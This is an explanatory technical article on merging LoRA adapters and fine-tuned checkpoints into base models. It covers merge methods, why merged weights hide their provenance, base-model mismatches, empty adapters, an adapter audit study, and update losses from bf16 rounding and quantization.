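# Provenance in model merging and adapter composition: hidden configuration errors and how to trace them

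## What happens to the weights when adapters are merged into a base model?

Model merging combines the weights (the stored numbers) of two or more related neural networks by arithmetic to make a single model, without further training. Developers usually do this to combine skills from separate training runs, such as mathematics, coding and a particular language. They often merge adapters, which are small sets of trained weights that change how a larger model behaves. By 2023, people had already made hundreds of thousands of adapters, according to *S-LoRA* (2023), a paper on running many adapters at once. A merge produces an ordinary model file that loads and runs like any other, and nobody can read directly from its weights which parts went into it or in what proportions. An error in the merge, such as the wrong version of a part or a wrong multiplier, can therefore be mistaken for a property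 of the model itself. Evidence of provenance, meaning where the parts came from and what people did to them, has to come from records or later investigation.

A model's weights are the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs at each layer. In a language model, most of them are in large matrices. Pretraining on a huge body of text first sets the weights, and fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on narrower data, adjusts them. The base model is the model to which a developer adds adapters. It may be fresh from pretraining or already tuned to follow instructions. A checkpoint is the set of files that stores one exact version of the weights.

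### LoRA and its configuration file

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new variant takes up as much room as the original. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, that meant 350 GB per variant. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper route called low-rank adaptation. They guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model, simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices. The original weight matrix W0, with d rows and k columns, stays frozen. Training touches only a matrix B with d rows and r columns and a matrix A with r rows and k columns. The update, meaning the change that the adapter makes to W0, is

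ΔW = (α/r) BA

The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64, and caps the number of independent directions in which the update can change the layer's output. The developer chooses the constant α, and α/r scales the whole update. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. The layer then outputs W0x + ΔWx for an input x, instead of W0x.

A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 65,536 weights, while the matrix itself holds about 16.8 million, or 256 times as many. Hu and colleagues cut the storage for a GPT-3 variant from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank-4 adapters on only two kinds of matrix in each layer.

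A and B alone do not determine the update, because α is in neither of them, and they carry no label for the base model. Those facts sit in a separate file. Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public repository of models, maintains a widely used adapter library called PEFT, and Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* shows what comes out when a developer saves a LoRA adapter: one file of trained matrices (6.3 MB for a model of 350 million weights) and one called `adapter_config.json`. The fields that matter here appear on Hugging Face's *LoRA* page:

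- `base_model_name_or_path` and `revision` give the name and the version of the base model. Both are empty by default.
- `r` and `lora_alpha` give the rank and α, and `rank_pattern` and `alpha_pattern` override them for particular layers.
- `use_rslora` changes the multiplier from α/r to α/√r. With r = 16 and α = 32, the first rule gives 2 and the second gives 8.
- `target_modules` lists the matrices to which the adapter applies.

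Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that when someone loads an adapter on its own, the software reads the name in the first field, fetches whatever base model it finds under that name, and applies the adapter to it. So the adapter is linked to its base by a line of text in a small file that anyone can edit.

### The merge formula and four ways to apply it

Merging adds the updates to the base for good:

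W = W0 + Σ λi ΔWi

Here ΔWi is the update from adapter i, and λi is the coefficient by which the developer multiplies that update before adding it. The computation is done matrix by matrix and produces a new checkpoint of the same shape and size as the base. Hu and colleagues described the simplest case, one adapter with λ = 1, and pointed out that subtracting the same update restores W0. Only someone who still has the adapter and knows its coefficient can do this.

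The formula also covers fully fine-tuned models, with ΔWi equal to the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on small models for finance and Thai, uses this to rewrite a weighted average of checkpoints as a base plus weighted updates, which requires the coefficients to add up to one. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), a theoretical study, drops that condition and lets each λi be any real number, positive or negative.

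In practice, a tool such as the popular MergeKit does the arithmetic. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), the user writes a short recipe that lists the source models and a merge rule, and MergeKit loads each source, matches its weight matrices to the others by name, and applies the rule. Models with different ancestors can use the same names and shapes, which is one way an adapter built for another base can get into a merge unnoticed.

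The rules differ in how they treat updates that disagree. Take a single weight, and suppose that three adapters change it by +6, −2 and +1, in units of 0.0001. (The scale is realistic. Yu and colleagues, whose method comes last below, found that supervised fine-tuning typically moves a weight by less than 0.002.)

A naive sum sets every λ to 1 and changes the weight by +5. Nothing limits the total change, so adding many adapters can move the weights far from those of any trained model.

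*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced task arithmetic, which multiplies the sum of the updates by a common factor λ. The developer chooses λ by testing several values on data held back from training. With λ = 0.4, a summed update of +5 changes the weight by +2. When Ilharco and colleagues added the updates for eight image-recognition tasks to one model, it kept on average 91.2% of the accuracy of eight separate specialist models. They also subtracted from GPT-2 an update trained on toxic comments, which cut its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

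In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) argued that updates interfere when they are simply added. Opposite signs cancel, and averaging dilutes the few changes that matter with the many that hardly do. TIES first trims each update, keeping only its largest values (the top 20% in the default recipe) and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then chooses the sign with the greater total magnitude and averages only the values with that sign. If trimming removes the +1, the positive total is 6 and the negative total is 2, so TIES drops the −2 and changes the weight by +6 times a final λ. On the larger of two text models, with held-out data for tuning, TIES scored 76.9 on average, compared with 73.3 for task arithmetic. The separate specialists scored 88.8, which is 11.9 points higher than TIES.

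DARE modifies updates before another rule merges them. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set a random share p of each update's values to zero and divided the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the expected total the same. With p = 0.5, one draw might keep the +6 and the +1 and double both, for a total of +14, which task arithmetic at λ = 0.4 would scale to +5.6. Other draws would give different results, but the average over all draws is the +2 of plain task arithmetic. Yu and colleagues could discard 90% of the changes, sometimes 99%, with little loss in performance. The method failed on models that had gone through further pretraining, where the changes reached about 0.03.

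TIES and DARE make a merge harder to trace than the formula suggests. The parts of an adapter's update that TIES keeps depend on the other adapters in the merge, while the parts that DARE keeps depend on a random draw. With either method, the final weights do not contain the full published update scaled by a single factor.

### Merging against run-time composition

The alternative is to keep the adapters as separate files and combine their effects while the model runs. With fixed coefficients and plain addition, the result is the same apart from rounding, because multiplying an input x by W0 + Σ λi ΔWi gives the same vector as computing W0x and each λi ΔWi x separately and adding the results. The choice depends on the resources each method needs and on which parts one wants to be able to separate later.

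Merging saves computation because the adapters add no work at answering time, and any software that runs the base model can run the merged one. Run-time composition saves storage. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred GPT-3 variants take about 354 GB as one base plus a hundred adapters, and 35 TB as full checkpoints. Run-time composition also lets one server handle requests for different adapters in the same batch, which is awkward when each adapter has been merged into its own copy of the weights. Because the adapters stay separate, an operator can check each file against a published original, switch it off to see what changes, or replace it alone.

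Composition can also change the mix of adapters for each input, which a single merged file cannot do. Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, trained 260 adapters for each of three base models and chose among them for every input. Their system runs the input once with all adapters attached, scores each one by how strongly it responds, keeps the top 20, and adds their outputs using multipliers proportional to their scores. Only the multipliers change between requests, so the adapter files stay intact and easy to identify. But there is no longer one model to describe, so an operator who wants to explain a particular answer needs the list of files and the 20 multipliers that applied to that request.

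### Why the sum does not identify its parts

An investigator who has the exact base model can subtract it from the merged weights to get the total update S = Σ λi ΔWi. Even if S is free of error, it does not determine which adapters produced it.

The smallest example needs only 2×2 matrices. A rank-1 update built from a vector v is the column v times the row v. Two such updates, from (1, 0) and (0, 1), add up to the identity matrix:

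```
[1 0]   [0 0]   [1 0]
[0 0] + [0 1] = [0 1]
```

So do the updates from (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2:

```
[0.5 0.5]   [ 0.5 -0.5]   [1 0]
[0.5 0.5] + [-0.5  0.5] = [0 1]
```

The first pair acts on each coordinate separately, while the second acts on the sum and the difference of the two coordinates. An adapter from one pair would behave differently from an adapter from the other if used alone, but both pairs add up to the same matrix. Any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors also gives this total, so there are infinitely many such pairs.

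The same holds for LoRA adapters of any size. Multiply each Bi by its coefficient and its α/r, and set the results side by side to form one wide matrix B. Stack the Ai on top of one another to form one tall matrix A. Then S = BA, and the inner dimension R is the sum of the adapters' ranks. (PEFT can build this object: its "cat" option, as Hugging Face notes, yields a single adapter whose rank is the sum of the ranks.) Now take any invertible R×R matrix M. Since

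(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

the new factors have the same product. Cut BM and M⁻¹A back into blocks of the old ranks, and out comes a new set of adapters, as many as before and of the same ranks, with the same sum. If M mixes columns only within a block, each adapter keeps its own update and merely stores it differently. Once M mixes across blocks, the individual updates generally change. In the 2×2 example B and A are both the identity, and M is the matrix with columns (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

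Coefficients are no easier to recover, because the merge uses only the product λ(α/r)BA. An adapter with α = 32 merged at λ = 0.5 gives the same weights as the same adapter with α = 16 merged at λ = 1. Updates from full fine-tuning have no rank limit, so one can split S into two updates by choosing any first update and taking the remainder as the second.

For these reasons, adapters cannot be recovered from the merged weights alone. An investigator who already has a collection of candidate adapters has a much better chance of identifying what was merged, because testing whether a known update fits is easier than reconstructing an unknown one.

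### Who merges

Some of the demand comes from people who combine other people's models. Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face's repository for models compatible with theirs and found 427 whose updates they could try adding. Yu and colleagues built a merged model with 7 billion weights that took first place in its size class on the public Open LLM Leaderboard.

Some laboratories also merge models and publish their methods. The Canadian company Cohere made merging a central step in building *Command A* (2025), a model with 111 billion weights. From one instruction-tuned checkpoint, it trained six experts (code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents, and answering from retrieved texts) and merged them. It then used reinforcement learning to train six more from the merged model, merged those, and trained the result further to improve its style. Cohere says merging lets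 teams work in parallel and lets the developer rebalance the skills afterwards without new training. Because of the last round of training, the released weights are not a weighted sum of any of the twelve experts' weights.

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) used merging to repair a small model's handling of long texts, which late training had damaged. The team averaged the model's final checkpoints, then used MergeKit to combine that average, weighted at 90%, with an earlier checkpoint that still handled long texts well, weighted at 10%. This restored the long-text score, and the team released the merged model.

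The practice has continued in 2026. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), the report on a set of Arabic models, describes its 27-billion-parameter pretrained model as a weighted sum of three checkpoints from different training recipes, with coefficients of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. This plain weighted sum did better than TIES, which the team also tried. The base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six checkpoints of a single pretraining run, with more weight on the later ones. However, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the team tested 22 merges and then stayed with a single unmerged checkpoint.

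These releases combine full checkpoints rather than LoRA adapters, but the arithmetic and the loss of information are the same. Readers know the proportions only because the laboratories chose to publish them.

### Three separate questions

What a merged file is, how its developer made it, and how it behaves are separate questions. The first is the easiest to answer. Two parties can check whether they hold the same checkpoint by comparing hashes, which are short values computed from the file that in practice change whenever the file does. Neither party needs to know anything about the base model or adapters that were merged.

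A hash does not help with the second question, which requires information from outside the weights. Different sets of adapters can produce the same weights, as the 2×2 example shows, and running the same DARE recipe with two random draws produces two different files.

A complete merge recipe is not enough to predict how much accuracy an adapter will keep. Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, took 81 LoRA adapters for the same base model, each at least 99% accurate on its own task, and merged each one repeatedly with random selections of the others. Some kept nearly all of their accuracy and some lost most of it. The size of an adapter's update predicted little, except that the adapters that lost the most accuracy had unusually large updates. The base model's performance on the task before any fine-tuning was a better predictor, but a developer has to run the base model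 to measure this.

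## How can an adapter built for another base model enter a merge unnoticed?

Software can add an adapter's update to any weight matrix that has the same number of rows and columns, and successive releases of a model often have matrices of the same shapes. For example, the 8-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have matrices of the same shapes but with different values. If a developer merges an adapter trained on Llama 3 8B into Llama 3.1 8B, the merge finishes and writes a normal checkpoint. This error is base mismatch, which means applying an adapter to a base model other than the one it was trained on.

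Bigger changes between releases would usually stop the merge, so the mistakes that go unnoticed are between closely related base models. *Heirloom* (2026), which covers moving personal adapters from one generation of phone models to the next, includes an upgrade to a base model with fewer layers. Three of every four layers in the new model also use a different kind of attention, with different matrices, so much of the old adapter would have nothing to attach to.

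When a developer loads an adapter on its own, the loading software fetches the base named in the configuration file, which gives some protection against a mismatch. But Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide also describes a function that attaches an adapter to a model already in memory, which leaves the choice of base to the developer. Merging four adapters into one base requires that choice, since the four configuration files may name different models. Hugging Face's troubleshooting guide tells users to load the base with the same code as in training. Its list of reasons for bad results covers random sampling, rounding, the wrong loading function and untrained layers, but does not mention a base from a neighbouring version.

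### What the update does on other weights

Each row of the LoRA matrix A measures how strongly a pattern is present in the layer's input, and the adapter adds the matching column of B to the output in proportion to that strength. Take a rank-1 adapter with A = (1, 0) that improves arithmetic. Suppose that on the original base, arithmetic questions reach this layer as the vector (1, 0) and cooking questions as (0, 1). The adapter responds to arithmetic with strength 1 and ignores cooking. Suppose further training of the base then rotates the two vectors to (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The same adapter now responds to arithmetic with strength 0.8 and to cooking with strength −0.6, so it helps less with arithmetic and interferes with cooking questions, which it previously did not affect.

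The effect of a base mismatch depends on how far apart the two bases are, and fine-tuning updates can transfer well between Llama 3 and 3.1. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the pretrained Llama 3 8B from its instruction-tuned version and added the difference to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. This raised its score on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths word problems, from 56.6 to 79.8, compared with 86.5 for Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. They also fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3 on Turkish and added that change to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7 to 43.2. The same procedure made almost no difference for Sinhala. These were full fine-tuning updates rather than LoRA adapters, but they were transferred between the same two versions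 that worry people who merge Llama adapters.

The same team then showed where such transfers fail. They took five checkpoints from the training run of OLMo 2 7B, an openly documented model, fine-tuned each on the same maths data, and applied the updates to one another's checkpoints. The last checkpoint scored 65.5 on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Its own update raised that to 75.5, the update from the checkpoint just before it raised it to 77.1, and the update from the earliest checkpoint cut it to 19.6. The matrices have the same shapes in every checkpoint, so software would add either of the transferred updates without raising an error.

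LoRA adapters can fall between these extremes. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, trained an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B and then continued the base model's pretraining on biomedical papers, shop reviews, computer science papers and news, in turn. After each stage, they put the old adapter on the updated base and ran MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The combination always scored lower than the adapter on its original base but higher than the updated base alone. The best of the four scores came after the last stage, when the base had received the most extra training, so the amount of further training is a poor guide to compatibility. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because news text resembles the original training data.

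Some developers therefore reuse adapters across versions on purpose. *PortLLM* (2024) presents this as an easy way to keep up with new releases and claims results comparable to fresh fine-tuning, while *MUSCLE* (2024) starts from the more cautious practice of retraining every adapter when the base changes. The mixed evidence suggests that accidental mismatches can be hard to catch. The first test would expose an adapter that wrecked the model, but if the adapter only lowers accuracy somewhat, the merged model just looks mediocre.

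### Adapters that change almost nothing

An adapter can also name the right base but have an update so close to zero that merging it has no effect. The B matrix starts at zero, so an adapter whose training failed or hardly began would have such an update. The file still looks normal. One public "code" adapter for Llama 3.1 changes essentially nothing, although its 160 MB file is larger than those of the four working adapters listed with it below.

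An empty adapter leaves the merged model intact, but the developer believes the model contains four adapters when it contains three. If coding doesn't improve, they may conclude that the adapter's coding ability was lost in the merge, or they may take good scores on everything else as evidence that four adapters can share one model without trouble.

### A two-check audit

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) came across both faults while preparing a study of how much a model forgets when developers merge public adapters into it. They used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as their base model and ran two checks on each candidate adapter.

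The first check compares the base model named in the adapter's configuration file with the base that will receive the merge. The names must match exactly. The second check measures the size of the update by rebuilding it for every layer, including the multiplier α/r or α/√r, and computing the Frobenius norm across the whole model (the square root of the sum of all squared entries). This norm must exceed 1.0.

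Four of six Llama adapters passed, with norms of 16.62 for maths, 1.73 for code, 1.55 for medicine and 1.07 for general language tasks. The empty code adapter failed with a norm of 0.02, which is a change of about 0.0000002 per weight if spread evenly over the roughly 7 billion weights in the affected matrices.

The sixth adapter had a norm of 46.1 and failed because its configuration file listed Llama 3 as its base model. Aharon and colleagues write that its public page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1. A copy of that page from March 2025, *Llama 3 8B Abomination LORA*, does not mention Llama 3.1, and the adapter's own name contains "Llama-3-8B". *Loras*, a collection by another user, HailJebus, shows that the adapter was last updated on 28 May 2024, about two months before Meta released Llama 3.1. The adapter's maker seems to have labelled it correctly. The error is more likely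 made by whoever picks such an adapter for a Llama 3.1 merge, and checking the configuration file can prevent it.

The cut-off for the norm is less secure than Aharon and colleagues suggest. They say that any value from 0.1 to 1.5 would lead to the same decisions, but 1.5 would reject the general-language adapter, which has a norm of 1.07. A cut-off of 1.0 works for this set of six, but only by a small margin. Because the cut-off is an absolute number, it could also reject a useful adapter that changes only a few layers.

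An adapter that passes the audit can still make the model worse. The unmerged model solved 70.7% of GSM8K, compared with 66.0% when only the maths adapter was applied and 65.4% with only the general-language adapter. The medical adapter gave 72.3%, a gain within the noise. The code adapter slightly lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

### The controlled additions

To test how the two rejected adapters affect a merge, Aharon and colleagues merged the four accepted adapters by adding them with every coefficient set to 1, then added the rejected ones separately and together. They also rebuilt their pre-audit selection, which had the two rejected adapters in place of the accepted code and medical adapters. Scores are the share of problems solved.

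| Adapters in the merge | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmerged base) | 0.707 | 0.628 |
| Four accepted | 0.615 | 0.476 |
| Four accepted + empty | 0.612 | 0.476 |
| Four accepted + wrong base | 0.381 | 0.409 |
| Four accepted + both rejected | 0.367 | 0.427 |
| Original selection: maths, general language, both rejected | 0.491 | 0.402 |

The empty adapter made no measurable difference, but the wrong-base adapter lowered the GSM8K score by 23.4 points. (The paper's text gives 22.2 points, which fits an earlier run in which the four accepted adapters scored 0.603.) With 1,319 problems in the test, the standard error of a score is about 1.3 points, so chance cannot explain this drop. The 6.7-point drop on HumanEval is less certain, because a score on 164 problems has a standard error of almost 4 points.

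With the original selection, plain addition lowers the GSM8K score from 0.707 to 0.491, a loss of almost 22 points. With the accepted selection, the score falls to 0.615, a loss of about 9. A researcher who never looked at the configuration files would attribute the extra 12 points to the merge method, because the experiment was meant to test the method and nothing in the output indicates another cause. A new method that limits the damage from one oversized update would then look like a breakthrough in merging. Aharon and colleagues suspect that some of the large losses in earlier papers arose this way, but they did not audit the adapters in those papers.

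Aharon and colleagues support the point with a second merge method, which removes from each new update the part that overlaps with earlier ones. It beat plain addition by 2 points on the accepted selection and about 3 on the original one, while changing the selection moved the score by 11 or 12 points under either method. Their conclusion that the choice of adapters matters more than the choice of method holds only for this second method. In the study's main comparison, on the accepted selection, task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.5 scored 0.705, compared with 0.603 for plain addition. Halving the updates therefore raised the score by about 10 points, nearly as much as the audit did. They do not report how task arithmetic performs on the original selection, so we do not know whether a smaller coefficient would also have limited the damage from the wrong-base adapter.

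The table also shows that the losses from individual adapters do not simply add up, which complicates the claim that a single adapter accounts for essentially all of the swing. The merge of the four accepted adapters and both rejected ones scored 0.367. The original selection, which was the same except that it lacked the accepted code and medical adapters, scored 0.491. So with the wrong-base adapter present, two small adapters that had passed the audit lowered the score by another 12 points. They seem to do far less harm without it. When the team merged the four accepted adapters one at a time, adding the code adapter first lowered the score by about 2 points, and adding the medical adapter last lowered it by about 1.

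### Was the wrong base to blame?

The experiment shows that this adapter badly damages this merge. Aharon and colleagues never tested the adapter on Llama 3, the base model it was built for, so the experiment does not show that the difference between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 caused the damage.

The adapter's training and the size of its update are other plausible causes. According to *Llama 3 8B Abomination LORA*, its maker built it for roleplay and storytelling and trained it on about a gigabyte of loosely structured text, then 100 MB of stories. Such training could well weaken a model's maths on any base. The four accepted updates have a combined norm of about 17 if they point in unrelated directions. The storytelling adapter's update has a norm of 46, and plain addition gave it full weight.

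In the same study, an adapter with the right base did comparable harm. When the team repeated the audit on Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, two of four candidates failed because their declared base was v0.1 or v0.2. Of the two that passed, the general-language adapter by itself lowered the GSM8K score by 13 points, from 0.498 to 0.365. The team did not merge the two rejected Mistral adapters, so the study measures the effect of a declared mismatch for only one adapter.

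Aharon and colleagues say the damage occurs because the update fits the weights of Llama 3 and is largely unrelated to those of Llama 3.1, so it acts like noise. They give no measurement to support this, and it fits poorly with the results of Lin and colleagues, who moved updates from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 with large gains. Both findings can be true, because Lin and colleagues used different updates and, in their Turkish experiment, tested Turkish but not maths. But their results make it hard to believe that moving an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 is enough by itself to cause a 23-point drop.

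The study did not run one simple test, which is to compare GSM8K scores for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with and without the storytelling adapter. A similar loss would point to the adapter's content or size, and no loss would point to the base mismatch. People have already merged the adapter into Llama 3 models, including *Llama 3 MopeyMule Blackroot 8B*, so the right base is easy to obtain. The study is a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, its controlled additions come from one run each, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. It makes a good case for checking adapters before a merge, but its figure for the effect of a base mismatch is best read as the effect of one particular adapter.

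### Why a quick behavioural test misses it

Aharon and colleagues used ten short prompts to test whether developers could simply try out each adapter instead of checking its documentation. They ran the base model with and without each adapter and compared the probabilities the two versions assigned to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Their main measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. They also compared short continuations and counted how often both versions ranked the same token first.

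The empty adapter was easy to spot because it had a divergence of zero, the same top token every time and identical continuations. The wrong-base adapter had a divergence of 0.10, while the four accepted adapters ranged from 0.01 to 0.42. Any upper limit low enough to reject the wrong-base adapter would also have rejected the maths adapter, which had the highest divergence. The wrong-base adapter was also within the range of the accepted ones on the other two measures.

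Aharon and colleagues attribute the coherent output to the fact that close relatives such as Llama 3 and 3.1 share most of their training. Task length probably matters too, because a maths solution can run to a hundred tokens or more and one wrong number spoils the answer. If an adapter caused a fatal error at 1% of the steps, a 100-step solution would be right only about 37% of the time, but a test that checked only the next token on ten prompts would most likely show nothing unusual. Scoring each adapter alone on a full benchmark is slower and would catch more problems, although the developer still could not tell from a bad score whether the base or the adapter's own training was at fault.

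### How often adapters name another base

The six Llama adapters were hand-picked, so Aharon and colleagues also searched Hugging Face's public repository for LoRA adapters for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and for Mistral 7B v0.3, shuffled the results and took 40 for each model. Of these 80 adapters, 62 loaded, but 41 of those listed a base model other than the target and 11 had an update below the cut-off. Only 6 of the 80 passed both checks, all of them for Llama. In further samples of 40 each for two smaller Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, 4, 5 and 3 adapters passed, for a total of 18 out of 200.

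As Aharon and colleagues say, the survey estimates the risk for someone who picks adapters from search results without opening the configuration file. It does not show that 91% of public adapters are broken. An adapter for Mistral v0.2 is sound for people who use v0.2, and a search for "mistral 7b" returns adapters for every version. That explains most of the Mistral result, in which 26 of 27 loadable adapters named another base. The sample also follows the site's search ranking. The risk for someone choosing this way looks high, though the exact rate depends on the search terms.

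The study also leaves at least four adapters unexplained. If 41 of the 62 loadable adapters failed the first check and 11 failed the second, at least 10 should have passed, but the study reports 6. Adapters that leave the base model's name blank might account for the difference. Some of the 11 "near-zero" updates may be merely small, since three of the four accepted Llama adapters had norms between 1 and 2.

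### One base model under several names

The first check compares text, but the same model can appear under several names. Aharon and colleagues checked against `NousResearch/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct`, a copy of Meta's model hosted by another organisation. Adapter makers often use other names. The configuration file in makeshn's *Upload adapter weights* lists `meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct`. The loading instructions in Roseshmay's *LED QA LoRA* use `meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct`, with an extra "Meta", and those for an adapter by mx003 use a copy whose name begins with `unsloth/`. All three names refer to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, but an exact comparison with the NousResearch name would reject them.

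Some of the 15 apparent mismatches in the Llama sample could therefore be false alarms, but the paper doesn't count them. Six Llama adapters did pass, so either their makers had all trained on the NousResearch copy or the software treats some names as equal, contrary to the paper's description of the check. The problem hardly affects the Mistral figures, because the declared versions there do differ. The storytelling adapter is also still a mismatch, because its file lists Llama 3 as its base.

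A developer who adopts the audit can avoid these false alarms by listing names that refer to the same weights and comparing file hashes to confirm each entry. Matching names can still refer to different weights, because a repository's owner can replace the files without changing the name.

Sometimes the labels contradict each other. An adapter published in *Codette* (Harrison, 2026) has "llama3.1-8b" in its name, but the accompanying text gives the plain pretrained Llama 3 8B as its base. One of the two must be wrong or out of date, and a text comparison can only show which name is in the configuration file.

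An adapter can also have more than one base model in its history, but its configuration file has room to name only one. The maker of the storytelling adapter first trained on the pretrained Llama 3, then merged the result into the instruction-tuned model and trained further there, hoping to bring back some of the pretrained model's style.

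## Which precision, scaling and file settings can spoil a merge without an error message?

A merge can go wrong even with the right base model and working adapters, because the software may lose or distort an update while it does the arithmetic or writes the files.

### Updates that vanish in rounding

Developers often store language-model weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with about 8 significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers grows with their size, and rounding erases any change smaller than half the gap, even one that matters to the model's behaviour. Just above 0.5 the gap is 0.0039, so if an adapter adds 0.001 to a weight of 0.5, the result rounds back to 0.5. Near 0.01 the gap is only 0.00006, so the same change survives almost intact.

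Merging several adapters one after another can make this worse. Suppose four adapters each add 0.001 to a weight of 0.5. If the tool rounds to bf16 after each addition, the weight stays at 0.5. If it adds all four updates at higher precision before rounding, it gets 0.504, which rounds to 0.5039. Two developers with the same adapters and coefficients can therefore end up with different weights.

*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) measured how much of an adapter's update was lost in a merge on Nemotron-3.5, an Nvidia model with 120 billion weights. The team, at Abacus.AI, kept the update very small because they wanted to correct small mistakes in long programming tasks without disturbing anything else. The median change was 1.5% of the gap between adjacent values that the file format can store, and only 2.6% of the weights that the adapter covers changed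 in the merge. The norm of the change in the stored weights was 34% of the norm of the adapter's update. The surviving part also pointed in a rather different direction (a cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 means the same direction), so only about 9% of the update remained along the direction that training had found. Larger updates survive better, and the surviving share rose from 7% after 5 training steps to 38% after 158.

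Their remedy is to round during training as well. At every step they add the update to the base, round the sum to the format of the final file, and compute the model's answers from the rounded weights, so the optimiser works only with changes that survive the rounding. The resulting model scored 69.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. An adapter trained on the same data without this step scored 63.5 after merging, and the unmodified model scored 63.3 in the same set-up. Both merges kept 34% of the update.

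Sandha and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate rounding as the cause. The ordinary adapter's training also didn't adjust for the 8-bit arithmetic that the serving software uses in its attention layers. The comparison also has no score for the ordinary adapter before its merge, so it is unclear how much performance it had to lose.

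The update's norm across all the affected matrices was 0.12. The audit by Aharon and colleagues uses a cut-off of 1.0, so it would have rejected this adapter as empty, although the model built from it gained several points. A low norm can mean that an adapter learned nothing, or that it learned changes too small for the file format to represent.

### How far merged and unmerged answers differ

Rounding changes individual answers more than it changes average scores. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to ignore unsupported hints such as "I believe the answer is B" in multiple-choice questions. They had merged the adapters into bf16 weights for their early tests and later checked whether this affected the results. Before checking, they decided to keep a merged result only if the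 merged and unmerged versions gave the same answer on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and none of three headline rates differed by more than 0.02.

Only 3 of 51 checkpoints met the rule. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, so merging changed the answers to about 30 to 260 prompts. But for all but one training method, the three rates, averaged over repeated runs, changed by 0.016 or less, so someone who cares only about overall scores could accept most of these merges.

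The exception was a reinforcement-learning method. After merging, Gemma models trained with it followed wrong hints of unfamiliar kinds 5.9 percentage points more often, which undid part of the training. Gupta and colleagues think the method makes small changes to many weights, which bf16 would round away. They switched to unmerged adapters for all their main results.

A developer can repeat this comparison for any merge, but the unmerged version is not always a perfect reference. When the adapter is in a separate file, serving software may round the base layer's output to bf16 before adding the adapter's contribution. Sandha and colleagues found that on a smaller model this left the adapter at 0.4 to 0.5 of its proper strength. When merged and unmerged answers differ, the version whose arithmetic matches training is the one to trust.

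### Quantized base models

Quantization stores weights in 8 or 4 bits, compared with 16 for bf16. A 4-bit format can represent at most 16 distinct values within each small block of weights, and a shared scale fits those values to the block. To save memory, developers often train an adapter on a 4-bit copy of the base model, then merge it into the 16-bit original.

The merge then combines the adapter with weights that were not used in its training. Suppose a weight is 0.034 in the original and 0.030 in the 4-bit copy, and the adapter adds 0.002. The model used 0.032 during training, but the merge produces 0.036. The difference between the two copies is twice the adapter's change. This is a mild form of base mismatch, and comparing model names may not reveal it because both copies come from the same release. The merged model need not be worse, since the original weights are more accurate, but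 it differs from the one the developer tested.

One way around this is to expand the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit, merge the adapter into them, and save the result at 16 bits. A reply in *Gemma4-e4b adaptors fuse after training , how?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, recommends this to a user struggling to merge an adapter into an 8-bit Gemma 4 model. The user's script had replaced some layers with full-precision weights and left the others quantized, but the configuration file still described a fully quantized model. The reply advises quantizing again only after a complete 16-bit merge works.

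Merging straight into 4-bit weights can erase an update. When Sandha and colleagues merged their adapter into Nvidia's low-precision release of Nemotron-3.5, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit matrices, 7% of the update's norm survived. No stored values changed in the 4-bit matrices. They estimate that the update would have to be about a hundred times larger to start changing those values.

In *PEAM*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026) give a figure for another 4-bit format, NF4. They built an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, using adapters on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. When they merged an adapter into an NF4 copy of the model with PEFT's standard function, about 37% of the update's entries below 0.005 became zero, compared with 0% in bf16. This figure comes from one sentence in an appendix and covers only one model.

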